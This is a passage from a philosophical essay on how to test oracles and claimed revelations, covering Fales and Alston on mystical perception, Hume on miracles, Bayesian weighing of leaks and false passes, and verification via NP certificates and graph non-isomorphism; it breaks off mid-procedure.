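Fales thinks this reasoning favours natural explanations. The anthropologist I. M. Lewis found that when mystics publicise their experiences, they tend to serve their own interests or their group's. Marginalised people use the experiences to demand justice, and ambitious people use them to claim leadership. Fales adds that small seizures in the brain's temporal lobes can produce powerful mystical experiences. He argues that together these findings explain visions of Jesus, Brahman and voodoo spirits alike, whereas a theist has to explain why God would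 appear in so many forms. He thinks it is too easy to simply add God to the natural explanation. One could equally say that God helped to crack his car's radiator overnight to punish him for his sins, since nobody knows exactly how cold the engine got.

In his reply in Peterson and VanArragon's book, Alston objects that Lewis concentrated on possession cults and that many people experience God without being in a trance. He also argues that a brain process doesn't rule out God, because brain processes are also the immediate cause of seeing a tree. He is right that finding the brain process settles little, but we can also explain how the tree causes the experience. Light bounces off the tree and into the eye, and if somebody cuts the tree down, people stop seeing it there. Fales complains that theists have offered no comparable account for God.

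Alston answers this too, arguing that people worked out the role of light in vision by starting from cases in which they really did see things. He concludes that anyone who denies that people ever perceive God has no basis for saying what God's role would have to be. Fales replies that believers may start from the experiences they consider genuine and work out God's role from those, but that they haven't done so.

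### Teresa's four tests

Mystics themselves have worried about false experiences. Teresa of Ávila, a sixteenth-century Spanish nun, wanted to distinguish the experiences God gave her from those produced by Satan or by what she called melancholy. She also had a worldly reason to want good tests, since the Inquisition regularly accused mystics, especially women, of fraud or demonic possession. Fales lists four of her tests and rejects them all as evidence.

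- **Good fruits.** A true experience should improve the mystic's character and leave her at peace. Fales answers that this is evidence only if Satan and natural causes can't do the same, and Teresa gives no independent reason to think so.
- **Vivid memory.** The same objection applies, since a false experience can be memorable too.
- **Agreement with Scripture.** The authority of Scripture rests largely on earlier revelations, so this test assumes that some revelations are genuine. A nun steeped in Scripture is also likely to have visions that agree with it, whatever causes them.
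- **A confessor's approval.** A false experience may convince a confessor as well.

Fales adds that the mystic or her community largely controls whether she passes the test. A nun can try to behave better, and her confessor belongs to the same Church, whereas a mushroom hunter cannot influence whether there is a morel.

These criticisms are strong objections to the idea that passing the tests shows an experience to be genuine. The tests are better for ruling out false messages. If God is anything like what Christians believe, the command to kill phenomenologists didn't come from him, and checking it against Scripture is enough to reject it. But a person who doubts whether any revelation is genuine can't use even that test without first deciding to trust some revelations.

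### What would make a prophecy a good test

Fales thinks prophecy is the best hope for checking mystical experience, because ordinary observers can usually find out whether a predicted event happened. He sets five conditions.

1. The event must be unlikely in itself. "Wars and rumors of wars" doesn't count.
2. The prophecy must not bring about its own fulfilment, and the event must be one that the prophet and his followers can't arrange.
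3. There must be proof that the prophet made the prediction before the event.
4. The prediction must be specific enough that nobody can reinterpret it afterwards to fit whatever happened.
5. The evidence that the event happened must not depend on the word of the prophet or of his partisans or tradition.

Failed predictions count as well as successful ones. Fales warns of what he calls the Jean Dixon fallacy, after the American astrologer Jeane Dixon, in which a clever prophet makes hundreds of risky predictions and relies on people to remember the few that came true. He says he knows of no recorded prophecy, in the Bible or elsewhere, that clearly meets all five conditions. He also considers several biblical prophecies demonstrably false, including the one in Matthew 16 about the coming of the Son of Man. But he gives this as his own assessment and doesn't survey the record in detail.

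Fales's five conditions don't rule out leaked information. He thinks that if a prediction did meet them, only extraordinary luck or a message from a being with superhuman foresight could explain it. But suppose a courtier overhears a king planning a surprise invasion and then prophesies its date and landing place. The invasion seems unlikely to everyone else, the courtier can't arrange it, and he can have witnesses to the date and wording of his prophecy. When the army lands, even his enemies will confirm that it did, so the prophecy meets all five conditions.

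Part of a prophecy may also come from the prophet. In *Knowledge by Way of Prophecy*, Rabinowitz examines the theory of the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who held that prophecy is a special way of forming beliefs and that God doesn't dictate its content. A belief is "safe", roughly, if it could not easily have been false. Rabinowitz argues that Maimonides' method is too risky for anyone to presume that its beliefs are safe, because the prophet has to interpret what appears to him and remember it correctly. A particular prophecy might still be safe, and the argument covers only Maimonides' model.

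The ancient philosopher Philo had a different model, in which the prophet's mind departs and God moves his tongue. The prophet therefore can't make a mistake, but Rabinowitz points out that a man whose mind is absent doesn't seem to believe anything, and so can't gain knowledge.

### Gale's objection

Alston's comparison with sight assumes that experiences like Bonnet's are a kind of perception. Gale (1994) denies this in *Why Alston's Mystical Doxastic Practice Is Subjective*. Alston defines a perceptual experience as one in which something seems to present itself to the subject, and Gale objects that dreams, after-images and pains also fit this definition.

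Gale proposes two requirements of his own. The first, which he calls metaphysical, is that the object must have a position in some dimension, not necessarily space, through which different perceivers can be causally connected to it. If you and a neighbour each see a grey cat, you can find out whether it was the same cat by comparing where and when you saw it. Two mystics who each meet a loving presence have no such way to tell whether they met the same one. The second requirement is that the experience must be open to tests of its causes, agreement between observers and successful prediction. He thinks the tests that religions offer instead are too weak, partly because religions have incompatible ideas of what counts as spiritual growth.

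Alston (1994), in *Reply to Commentators*, answers that God can be distinct from everything else without having a location. He adds that people often recognise things without perceiving any unique feature. You may recognise a friend's house on sight, although houses elsewhere look just like it, because you believe it is the only such house in the area. A mystic may use background beliefs about God in the same way. To "verify" something is just to show that it is true, and Alston thinks Gale gives no reason why only the tests Gale favours can do that.

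Alston also narrows his definition of perception by requiring that the object seem external to the mind and present now, which excludes introspection and memory. He deliberately allows for hallucinations because he is defining what makes an experience perceptual, not what makes it accurate. He accepts that a person might mistake a vivid mental image for a real dagger. Someone testing an oracle can therefore accept his definition and still not know whether anyone is really communicating.

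The comparison with the house also has a weakness. You could confirm your belief about your friend's street by reading the street sign or ringing the bell. But the mystic's background beliefs come from a religious tradition, and other traditions would supply different ones. Alston acknowledges this problem and tries to solve it in his book *Perceiving God*.

### An oracle that marks its own answers

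Alston wants people to trust their senses first and then use what they learn to build evidence that the senses are reliable. Philosophers have worried that this makes such evidence far too easy to get, a problem usually called bootstrapping or easy knowledge.

Jonathan Vogel gave the best-known example in 2000. A driver trusts her fuel gauge without knowing whether it works. When it reads "full", she believes the tank is full, and so concludes that the gauge was right. She does this every day for weeks without ever checking the tank, and decides that the gauge is reliable. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects every theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know it is reliable.

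The procedure can be even simpler with an oracle. A woman asks it ten questions about the dead and cannot check any of the answers. She then asks the oracle whether each answer was right. It says yes every time, so she gives it ten out of ten.

She has clearly learned almost nothing about whether the oracle knows the dead, but it is surprisingly hard to say where she went wrong. If she was entitled to believe each answer, then each time she had an answer that seemed true and a record that the oracle had given it. Concluding that the oracle was right each time, and counting those successes, looks like ordinary reasoning.

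Several theories of knowledge seem to permit this. Vogel aimed his example at reliabilism, which counts a true belief as knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer knows the process is reliable. On that view, if the oracle is reliable, the woman knows each answer and can apparently add up her successes. Swinburne's principle seems to permit it too, because it lets her believe each answer unless she has a reason against it.

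One way to block the procedure is to require her to have reason to trust the oracle before she believes its answers. But if this rule applies to every source, the problem with the milk returns, because nobody has an independent reason to trust the senses. Some philosophers, such as Crispin Wright, therefore hold that we are entitled to accept certain basic assumptions without evidence. This entitlement may cover the reliability of the senses, which we can't do without, but it would be hard to extend to an oracle.

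Other philosophers think she may believe the oracle's answers but may not treat its score as evidence that it is reliable. Michael Titelbaum objects to what he calls "no-lose" investigations, which can support a hypothesis but never count against it. The driver's investigation is one, because a broken gauge would get the same perfect record. Michael Bergmann is more lenient and thinks circular support can be harmless, but only when a person has no doubts about the source. Even on his view, the score doesn't help the woman if she asked the oracle to mark itself because she had begun to wonder about it.

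Alston rejects such scores too. He imagines a crystal-ball gazer who confirms each claim by consulting the ball again, and calls this self-support trivial because any consistent practice could achieve it. The senses support themselves in a more significant way, because they have enabled people to predict events and discover how eyes and ears work. This support is still circular, but the senses could have failed to provide it.

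The oracle's ten yeses make it unlikely that it answers by tossing a coin, which would give ten yeses in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. But a fraud would say yes every time, and so might a voice made by the woman's own mind. She would have learned more from a no. If the oracle says that its fourth answer was wrong, either that answer or the correction is wrong, so it has certainly made a mistake. Asking a source to judge its own answers can therefore expose a bad source, but passing this test is very little evidence that a source is good.

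### Why the Vatican rarely rules that a vision is supernatural

The Catholic Church has investigated claimed revelations for centuries, and in 2024 it changed what its investigations are supposed to decide. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican office responsible for doctrine, replaced rules from 1978 with its *Norms for Proceeding in the Discernment of Alleged Supernatural Phenomena*.

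Under the new norms, the local bishop appoints a commission that includes a theologian, a canon lawyer and an expert suited to the case. None of them may have ties to the people or events involved. They question witnesses under oath and can send material to a laboratory. They look for signs that support a claim, including the honesty and mental balance of the people involved, agreement with doctrine, good fruits, and unpredictability that shows those people did not initiate the event. They also look for signs against it, including factual and doctrinal errors, the pursuit of money or fame, immoral acts, and psychosis or collective hysteria.

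Two of Teresa's tests, good fruits and agreement with doctrine, are still in use. Vivid memory is not among the criteria. A confessor may not testify about anything he heard in confession. Unpredictability helps rule out deliberate fraud but not hallucination, since people don't plan their hallucinations either.

The bishop then proposes one of six conclusions, which the Dicastery has to approve.

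| Conclusion | When it applies | What the bishop does |
|---|---|---|
| *Nihil obstat* ("nothing stands in the way") | There are many signs of the Holy Spirit at work and no serious risks so far | May promote the devotion, including pilgrimages |
| *Prae oculis habeatur* ("let it be kept in view") | There are important good signs but also some confusion or risk | Examines the matter further with the recipients and clarifies doctrine if necessary |
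| *Curatur* ("it is being taken care of") | There are significant problems, but the devotion has spread widely and borne good fruits | Neither bans nor encourages it, and tries to redirect it |
| *Sub mandato* ("under a mandate") | The phenomenon has much good in it, but some people are exploiting it | Takes over pastoral leadership of the place, unless the Holy See delegates someone else to do so |
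| *Prohibetur et obstruatur* ("it is forbidden and to be blocked") | There are some good elements but very serious risks | Publicly forbids adherence and explains why |
| *Declaratio de non supernaturalitate* ("declaration that it is not supernatural") | Proven facts show that it is not supernatural, for example because the visionary admits lying | Declares this publicly |

None of the six is a finding that the phenomenon came from God. Only the pope can authorise a procedure that might lead to such a finding, and popes have rarely done so in recent centuries.

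The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith gives several reasons for the change. Waiting for a ruling on supernatural origin had made cases very slow, and no more than six had been officially resolved since 1950. Bishops sometimes worded positive rulings as if Catholics had to believe in the event, which the Church has never required. Rulings could also change. In one case, a bishop ruled in 1956 that alleged apparitions were not supernatural, and the Vatican agreed in 1957 and again in 1974. A later bishop approved the devotion in 1996, another declared the apparitions supernatural in 2002, and in 2020 yet another restored the negative judgement at the Vatican's request.

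These reasons are mostly practical, and the Dicastery doesn't claim that nobody can ever know where a vision came from. Still, the bishops in that case reached opposite conclusions, even with an institution's resources and several decades. Under the norms, a confession of fraud can also settle that an event was not supernatural, but no listed discovery would settle that it was.

The Church can leave open whether an apparition is genuine. *The grotto and the Gospel* (Catholic World Report, 2026) explains, in connection with Pope Leo XIV's visit to Lourdes, that Catholics hold public revelation to be complete in Christ, so no apparition can add to it. A pilgrim can pray at Lourdes without deciding what appeared there. A man whose private voice tells him to sell his house and give the money to a stranger has more need to know whether the voice is genuine.

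### When a rival explanation is live

Alston is right that people can't check every source before trusting any, because checking one source means relying on another. Fales accepts that no check would satisfy a complete sceptic, and his own cross-checks rely on sight and hearing.

But credulity is not enough to justify trust for many of the people who most need to test an oracle. When Alston himself discusses how to check a man's claim that he saw a Russian plane, he asks whether the man was drugged or drunk. By that standard, a person who meets beings on DMT or hears a voice during a high fever has reason from the start to doubt that the experience is reliable.

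A defender of the DMT beings could reply that the drug may let people perceive something real. Knowing that a drug brought on an experience doesn't by itself show whether the beings were real or hallucinated. Both explanations predict the experience, so to choose between them, the person needs evidence that is more likely if one is true than if the other is. Fales says in Peterson and VanArragon's book that someone perceives God only if the experience would not have happened without God's influence. Similarly, if the drug would have produced the same experience even if the beings didn't exist, the person wasn't perceiving them.

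Alston would call it a double standard to make revelation pass checks that rely on the senses when the senses have been checked only against themselves. That would be a fair charge if circular reasoning were the only difference between them. But the refrigerated milk could have soured first, whatever anyone believed about refrigerators. Spiritual tests can fail too, as Alston says, since a mystic may never become a better person. But a person may also become kinder after a moving hallucination, so passing such a test does little to distinguish revelation from hallucination. Alston thinks it unfair to demand stronger checks when God's nature makes them impossible. Fales compares this to lowering the standard of proof for crimes that are hard to prove, and says that we should admit ignorance instead. Fales has the better argument here, because a claim isn't more likely to be true just because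 it is hard to check.

The dispute is more evenly balanced when there is no particular reason for suspicion. Suppose a healthy, sober woman hears a voice say that her brother has fallen down his cellar stairs. Swinburne's principle lets her believe it for now. Fales would point out that her own mind might have produced the voice. But she doesn't have to settle this before she phones her brother. If he answers from his kitchen, the voice was wrong. If he has fallen, she was right to call, but the voice may still have had an ordinary cause, since she could have heard the fall herself if he lives next door.

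## How much should a correct answer raise trust in the source?

Suppose the brother has fallen, and lives too far away for his sister to have heard the fall. The voice was right about this, and she has to decide how much more to trust it than she did before she phoned. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

*Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (Millican, 2025) describes a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. Suppose the test gives the right result 999 times in 1,000, whether or not the person has the condition. If a billion people take it, about 1,000 of them have the condition, and 999 of those test positive. But one in 1,000 of the healthy people also tests positive, which is about a million people. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the condition. The result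 is strong evidence, because it raises the chance about a thousandfold, but the chance was only one in a million to begin with. People who look only at the test's accuracy and conclude that they are 99.9% likely to have the condition commit what psychologists call the base rate fallacy.

Bayes' rule does the same sum without the billion people. To compare two explanations of some evidence, take the odds between them before the evidence came in (the prior odds) and multiply by how much likelier the evidence is under one than under the other:

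odds afterwards = prior odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true ÷ chance of the evidence if B is true)

In the example, the prior odds of having the condition are 1 to 999,999. A positive result is 999 times more likely in someone who has it than in someone who doesn't, so the odds become 999 to 999,999, or 1 to 1,001.

When there are more than two explanations, each gets a score equal to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if that explanation is true. Its new probability is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

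### Four explanations of one success

Suppose a source has to name a secret combination with 125,000 possibilities, which is the number for a padlock that the psychiatrist Stevenson, in *The Combination Lock Test for Survival* (1968), proposed for testing messages from the dead. The source names a combination, and the check reports a success. There are four explanations to compare:

- **G:** the source is genuine and knew the combination.
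- **L:** nothing unusual is going on, and the source got it right by luck.
- **K:** the combination leaked.
- **F:** the check gave a false pass.

The priors below are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. G gets one chance in a million, K and F get one in a thousand each, and L gets the rest. The calculation also assumes that G, K or F would always produce an apparent success.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of apparent success | Prior × chance | Share after one success |
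|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.05% |
| L | 0.997999 | 0.000008 | 0.000008 | 0.4% |
| K | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 49.8% |
| F | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 49.8% |

The products add up to about 0.002009, so the probability of G is now 0.000001 ÷ 0.002009, or about 0.05%. The success has made G about 500 times as likely as before, but that is still only one chance in 2,000. The probability of luck has fallen from near certainty to 0.4%. So the person can be confident that the success wasn't luck, but it almost certainly came from a leak or a false pass.

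More successes would barely raise G's share. Suppose the source names another thousand combinations and passes every time. Luck is now practically ruled out, but G's share is 0.000001 ÷ 0.002001, which is still 0.05%. An assistant who whispered the first number can whisper the next thousand, and a drug that makes wrong digits look right can go on doing so. The extra successes don't count against K or F, because they are just as likely under K and F as under G.

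A better-designed test does help. Suppose the person arranges the test so well that K and F each have a prior of only one in 100 million. Counting in millionths, the products after one success are 1 for G, 8 for L, and 0.01 each for K and F. G's share is 1 ÷ 9.02, or about 11%. Luck is now the main alternative to G, and repeating the test is a good way to rule it out. After a second success, with a freshly chosen combination, the product for L drops to 0.000064, and G's share is 1 ÷ 1.020064, or about 98%.

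Trust can hardly go any higher. The odds of G cannot exceed its prior odds against the explanations that predict the same run of successes, however long the run. Each success multiplies the probabilities of G and those rivals by the same number, so their ratio stays the same, and any other explanation that survives lowers the odds of G further. The limit is 1 to 2,000 in the careless test and 50 to 1, or just over 98%, in the careful one. Being 99.9% sure would require making K and F together about a thousand times less likely than G before the test starts.

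All this assumes that a leak or false pass, once it occurs, continues in later tests. The result changes a lot if each test has its own separate risk. With the careless figures, if the person uses a different assistant, place and checker each time so that no failure carries over, an impostor needs a new one-in-500 failure for every success. Two successes then bring G to about 20%, and three bring it to about 99%. Three careless tests with nothing in common are therefore worth more than a thousand that share a hidden flaw. Unfortunately, someone who checks a voice alone uses the same brain in every test, so a fault in it could affect them all.

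### Hume and his critics

Hume made this kind of comparison, without the arithmetic, in the chapter on miracles in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He imagines someone telling him that they saw a dead man come back to life, and asks whether it is more probable that this person should "either deceive or be deceived" or that the event really happened. In his view, testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself.

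Hume's argument covers only the evidence of witnesses, as Parsons points out in *Hume on Miracles*. But the nineteenth-century mathematician Poisson, in *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements*, applied the same reasoning to what people see for themselves. He thought that if something seems to happen contrary to the laws of nature, it could be reasonable to conclude that our senses had deceived us. A person who watches the lock spring open no longer depends on a witness who might lie, but F still applies.

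Millican credits Hume with spotting the base rate fallacy before it had a name. The philosopher of science John Earman is much less impressed. In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), he translates Hume's maxim into probabilities and finds that it is almost a tautology, because it amounts to the claim that testimony makes a miracle credible only if it makes the miracle more likely than not. Whether testimony meets that standard depends on the actual probabilities, which Hume does not supply.

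Earman also examines an objection by Bayes's friend Richard Price, who noticed that people often believe very improbable things on slight testimony, and are right to. Suppose a witness who is wrong one time in ten says that ticket 79 has won a lottery. If her mistakes don't favour any particular number, the chance that 79 won is 90%, even with a million tickets. A defender of oracles might ask why a correct combination deserves more suspicion than a lottery result.

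A mistaken lottery witness could have named any of the losing tickets, so she would hardly ever have named ticket 79 by mistake. Earman contrasts this with an urn that holds one white ball and 999 black ones. The same witness, who is also wrong about colours one time in ten, says that somebody drew the white ball. Every time she is wrong about a black ball, she says "white", and the chance that the ball really was white is only 1 in 112. The lottery report would also be much weaker evidence if she had bet on ticket 79.

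Checks on an oracle can resemble either case. A checker who knows what the source said and reports only that it matched is like the witness at the urn, because if the source was wrong, the only mistaken report she can make is that it matched. If she reads the combination aloud without having heard the source's answer, she is closer to the lottery witness, because a random misreading would rarely produce the number the source gave.

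Earman's main point against Hume concerns the number of witnesses. The mathematician Charles Babbage argued in the 1830s that enough independent witnesses could make any miracle credible if each told the truth more often than not. Earman shows that they can be less reliable than that, as long as each is more likely to report the miracle if it happened than if it didn't, by a margin that doesn't shrink towards zero as witnesses are added. If each is ten times as likely to report a real miracle as a false one, and the prior odds are a million to one against, six witnesses bring the odds to even and eight bring them to 100 to 1 in favour.

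This works only if the witnesses are independent, meaning that once the facts are fixed, what one says doesn't affect how likely another is to say the same. Earman doesn't believe in alien abductions, even though many people report them and draw similar pictures of their captors. He attributes the similarity to television and other media, and says a piece of a flying saucer would sway him more. Ahmed (2015), in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses*, goes further and argues that even witnesses who haven't colluded lack the independence needed to challenge Hume. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a blog that explains Ahmed's argument, says that probably no real case meets the formal requirement.

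Earman and Ahmed disagree about Hume, but their advice for a person testing an oracle is much the same. A thousand successes with the same drawer, assistant and pair of eyes are not independent evidence, because a fault in any one of these could account for every success.

### Dead hypotheses that come back

A figure like "one in a million" for G could come from the physicist E. T. Jaynes's method for finding out what a person already believes. In *Queer uses for probability theory*, Jaynes (2003) asks how likely it is that a Mr Smith has perfect extrasensory perception and can always guess which number you have written down. Zero is too dogmatic an answer, because then no evidence could ever change your mind. Jaynes suggests imagining how much evidence would leave you perplexed. If you write numbers from 1 to 10, each correct guess multiplies the odds of perfect perception against luck by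 ten. Someone who would begin to waver after six correct guesses therefore started at about a million to one against.

Most people who try this will also start to wonder, around the third or fourth guess, how Mr Smith is doing it, and will look for a trick, such as a mirror.

Jaynes applied the same analysis to published experiments with a Mrs Stewart, who made 37,100 guesses at cards with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. Luck would give about 7,420 correct guesses, and she had 9,410. The chance of doing that well by luck is around 1 in 10¹³⁹. Jaynes still did not believe that she was telepathic. Before the experiment, he would have considered trickery or faulty record-keeping too improbable to mention. But the data made luck so unlikely that these explanations became plausible again, and he had thought them far more probable than telepathy from the start. He called this the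 resurrection of dead hypotheses. It means that a more astonishing result only gives a reader who already thinks deception likelier than telepathy a stronger reason to suspect deception.

The same thing happened in the worked example. K and F had a combined prior of 0.2%, and most people would have ignored them until the lock opened. Their combined probability then rose to 99.6%.

The essayist Gwern reached a similar conclusion about the test that the narrator sets the cactus person. In *DMT Factoring Experiment Cost Estimate*, he advises against using the RSA numbers, a set of very large numbers published as a factoring challenge. If a DMT user came back with the right factors of one, it would prove only that someone had stolen the answers or hacked a computer. Either is very unlikely, but he considers it far less likely that the beings are real.

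This reasoning can become an excuse for never believing anything new. In the 1950s George Price (no relation to Hume's critic) argued that extrasensory perception was incompatible with science, and that fraud or error therefore better explained its successes. Meehl and Scriven, in *Compatibility of Science and ESP*, replied by comparing him to someone who insisted that Michelson and Morley were liars. The two had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, a medium that physicists of their day wrongly believed must exist.

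Meehl and Scriven have a point, which limits what a sceptic may do with K and F but doesn't restore the weight of the oracle's thousand successes as evidence. If the sceptic says that a leak is a thousand times likelier than a genuine source, he should be able to describe the leak and agree that some precaution would make it less likely. Once the experimenters have taken that precaution, he has to lower his figure. A sceptic whose suspicion of fraud stays the same under any controls has given up on testing, and his disbelief is no longer much evidence about the source for anyone else.

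### The chance that the safeguards don't work

The careful test put K and F at one in 100 million each. Somebody would have to argue for those figures, perhaps from the thickness of the safe and the number of people who knew the combination, and the argument might contain a mistake.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem in reports on possible catastrophes. When experts calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they have really given its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

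P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The chance of disaster is then at least one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure.

An error rate of one in a thousand is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. Studies of hospital drug charts suggest that staff get the dose wrong 1 to 2% of the time, although lives depend on it. Physicists make mistakes too. A particle accelerator in New York had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument for its safety. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but nobody would be around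 to observe an Earth that hadn't.

The formula greatly weakens the careful test. Let X be a leak. If the argument for the safeguards is sound, the chance of a leak is one in 100 million. If it is flawed, we can put the chance back at the original one in a thousand. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, K is just over one in a million, about a hundred times the figure the person had been using. The same goes for F. G then cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 + 1.01 + 1.01), or about 33%, however many locks the source opens.

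Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the remaining doubt. Suppose each of two independent safeguards would keep the chance of a leak at one in 100 million if it worked, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worthless. Both are worthless only one time in a million, so K falls to about 1.1 in 100 million. If F falls as far, G can rise back to almost 98%. But the safeguards have to fail independently, which is hard to arrange for F while one impaired person is responsible for both.

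The formula also applies to the sceptic. Suppose a sceptic gives a claimed oracle a one-in-a-trillion chance of being genuine because physics seems to rule it out. If that argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and the oracle would then have a one-in-a-million chance of being genuine, the prior should be about one in a billion. Very small probabilities, even those above zero, are hard to defend on either side.

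### Records that are too good

The worked example assumed that a genuine source never fails, but many claimed oracles are described as fallible. Mediums say that the dead are hard to hear, and people forget what they learned in visions. If a genuine source would be expected to make mistakes, a perfect record can be evidence that the source is not genuine.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated how additional agreement between witnesses can weaken the evidence from a police line-up. Based on earlier experiments, they assumed that a witness at a fair line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also allowed a small chance that the whole line-up is biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous. In a biased line-up, they assumed, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether he is guilty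 or not. The first few witnesses who agree make guilt more likely. After that, continued unanimity starts to suggest bias, because a fair line-up would have produced some disagreement. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. If one in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%.

Gunn and colleagues found the same idea in the Talmud, which says that the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, had to acquit a defendant if every judge found him guilty.

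Suppose a genuine spirit would get a combination through only half the time, while a leak or a false pass would work every time. With the low figures for K and F from the careful test, G is at about 93% after two successes out of two. After ten out of ten it is below 5%, because a genuine spirit had less than one chance in a thousand of such a streak. A few wrong answers would have been better evidence for a genuine spirit, since a leak or a false pass would not have produced them.

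### What a miss shows

The more likely a genuine source would be to answer correctly, the more a wrong answer counts against the claim that a source is genuine. Suppose the maker of a sealed device says it never errs, and we allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone copies its answer down incorrectly. A device that guesses at random would almost certainly be wrong. A single wrong answer therefore makes the odds that the device is genuine about a thousand times worse, and few such claims would still be credible after that.

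A miss is much weaker evidence against a source if a genuine one would usually have failed too. Gwern expects that most attempts to question DMT beings would end without an answer, or with one the person couldn't remember. Someone might even feel sure of having received the factors they had asked for, he adds, and wake up with "a smell of turpentine prevails throughout". If real beings would get an answer through only one time in ten, each miss multiplies the odds that they are real by about 0.9, so ten misses still leave a third of the original odds. By Gwern's calculation, ten questions without a reply are compatible with a reply rate as high as 28%.

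A believer who blames misses on a bad connection, however, must also count the hits as weaker evidence. If a genuine source would succeed only one time in ten, a success favours it over luck by 12,500 to 1 instead of 125,000 to 1.

The record also has to include the misses. Someone who tries 10,000 combinations has about an 8% chance of hitting the right one by luck, and if he mentions only the hit, his listeners will think the chance was one in 125,000. Fales's complaint about prophets who rely on people to forget their failures is about the same mistake.

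Some misses make later successes more convincing. If a checker has passed every answer so far, a single recorded failure makes F less likely, at least in the form where every answer looks right. Stevenson wanted mediums to try his lock while its owner was still alive. If they failed then, a success after the owner's death would be harder to explain as something they had picked up from the owner in life. Failure after the owner's death would show much less, since Stevenson thought that even a surviving spirit might have trouble remembering six digits.

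## How can someone check an answer they could not have found?

Someone using Stevenson's padlock to test a medium's answer doesn't need to know the combination, because the lock opens only for the right one. Some arithmetic problems allow the same kind of check. Suppose a woman asks a source for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give 8,051. Working by hand, she could divide 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, but she would fail 22 times before she reached 83. If the source gives "83 and 97", she can check the answer in one line: 83 × 97 = 8,300 − 249 = 8,051.

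The two factors are a certificate, like the route through the maze. With longer numbers, finding the factors becomes much harder than checking them. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no published method would let an ordinary computer recover them from the product within a lifetime. The check works just as well if the source is a liar, and anyone else can repeat it.

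### Why "yes" is often easier to check than "no"

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, groups yes-or-no questions of this kind into a class called NP. For these questions, every true "yes" has a certificate that a checker can test quickly, and no false "yes" has one. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. *MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of colouring a network of dots and lines with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. A source that says this is possible can hand over a colouring, and the checker looks at each line once. If it is impossible, no colouring will pass, however clever or dishonest the source is.

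P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP is also in P. Most researchers think the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

Suppose the source says instead that a network of a thousand dots can't be coloured with three colours. It could list every colouring and point out the flaw in each, but the list would be too long to read in a lifetime. In *Testing Hypercomputers*, Taranovsky (2012) notes that "no" answers to NP questions don't seem feasible to check in general. Claims that something is the best are hard to check for the same reason. A courier can measure a 90-kilometre route that a source gives him, but he can't tell from that whether a shorter one exists.

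Some questions have certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers. If someone asks whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 80, the source can answer "no" and add that 8,051 is 83 × 97 and that both factors are prime. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, so the only other factors of 8,051 are 1 and itself.

It is sometimes possible to get a certificate from a source that only says yes or no. If 8,051 has any factors besides 1 and itself, at least one of them is 89 or less. The woman can ask whether there is a factor between 2 and 45, then keep halving the remaining range. After at most seven questions, she has a single number left and can test whether it divides 8,051. If it doesn't, the source has given at least one wrong answer.

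In ordinary life people often have to accept looser certificates. In *The NP genie*, Aaronson imagines a genie that can only answer by pointing to evidence that any competent person could judge without trusting the genie. He would like to ask it where the remains of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 are, and searchers could check the answer by going there and finding the wreckage. He would also like to know where the Ark of the Covenant is, but one of his readers asked how anybody could verify that an old chest was the Ark. Another reader pointed out that a plan could convince people and still not work. In mathematics the checker can fix the rule for accepting a certificate in advance and prove that it never accepts a wrong one, but there is no such rule for judging a plan to stop climate change.

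Aaronson adds that if the genie provides no evidence, that shows there is none. This holds for a genie already known to be all-knowing. But an untested source may be silent because it is ignorant, so its silence is another "no" that nobody can check.

### Testing whether two networks differ

Random questions let us check some "no" answers that have no known certificate. For example, suppose one drawing has six dots joined in a ring, and another has six dots joined as two separate triangles. Both have six lines, with two at every dot, but no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. Mathematicians call such drawings graphs, and call two graphs isomorphic if they are the same apart from the labels. It is easy to see that these two are not isomorphic, but with thousands of dots it can be very hard.

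If a source says that two large graphs are the same, it can prove this by listing which dot in one matches which dot in the other. If it says they are different, there may be nothing comparable to show. When Ji and colleagues wrote in 2020, nobody knew of a short certificate that would work for every pair. But the checker can do this:

1. Flip a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. Shuffle the labels of its dots at random and show the result to the source.
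3. Ask which of the two graphs it came from.
4. Repeat with a new coin flip and a new shuffle.

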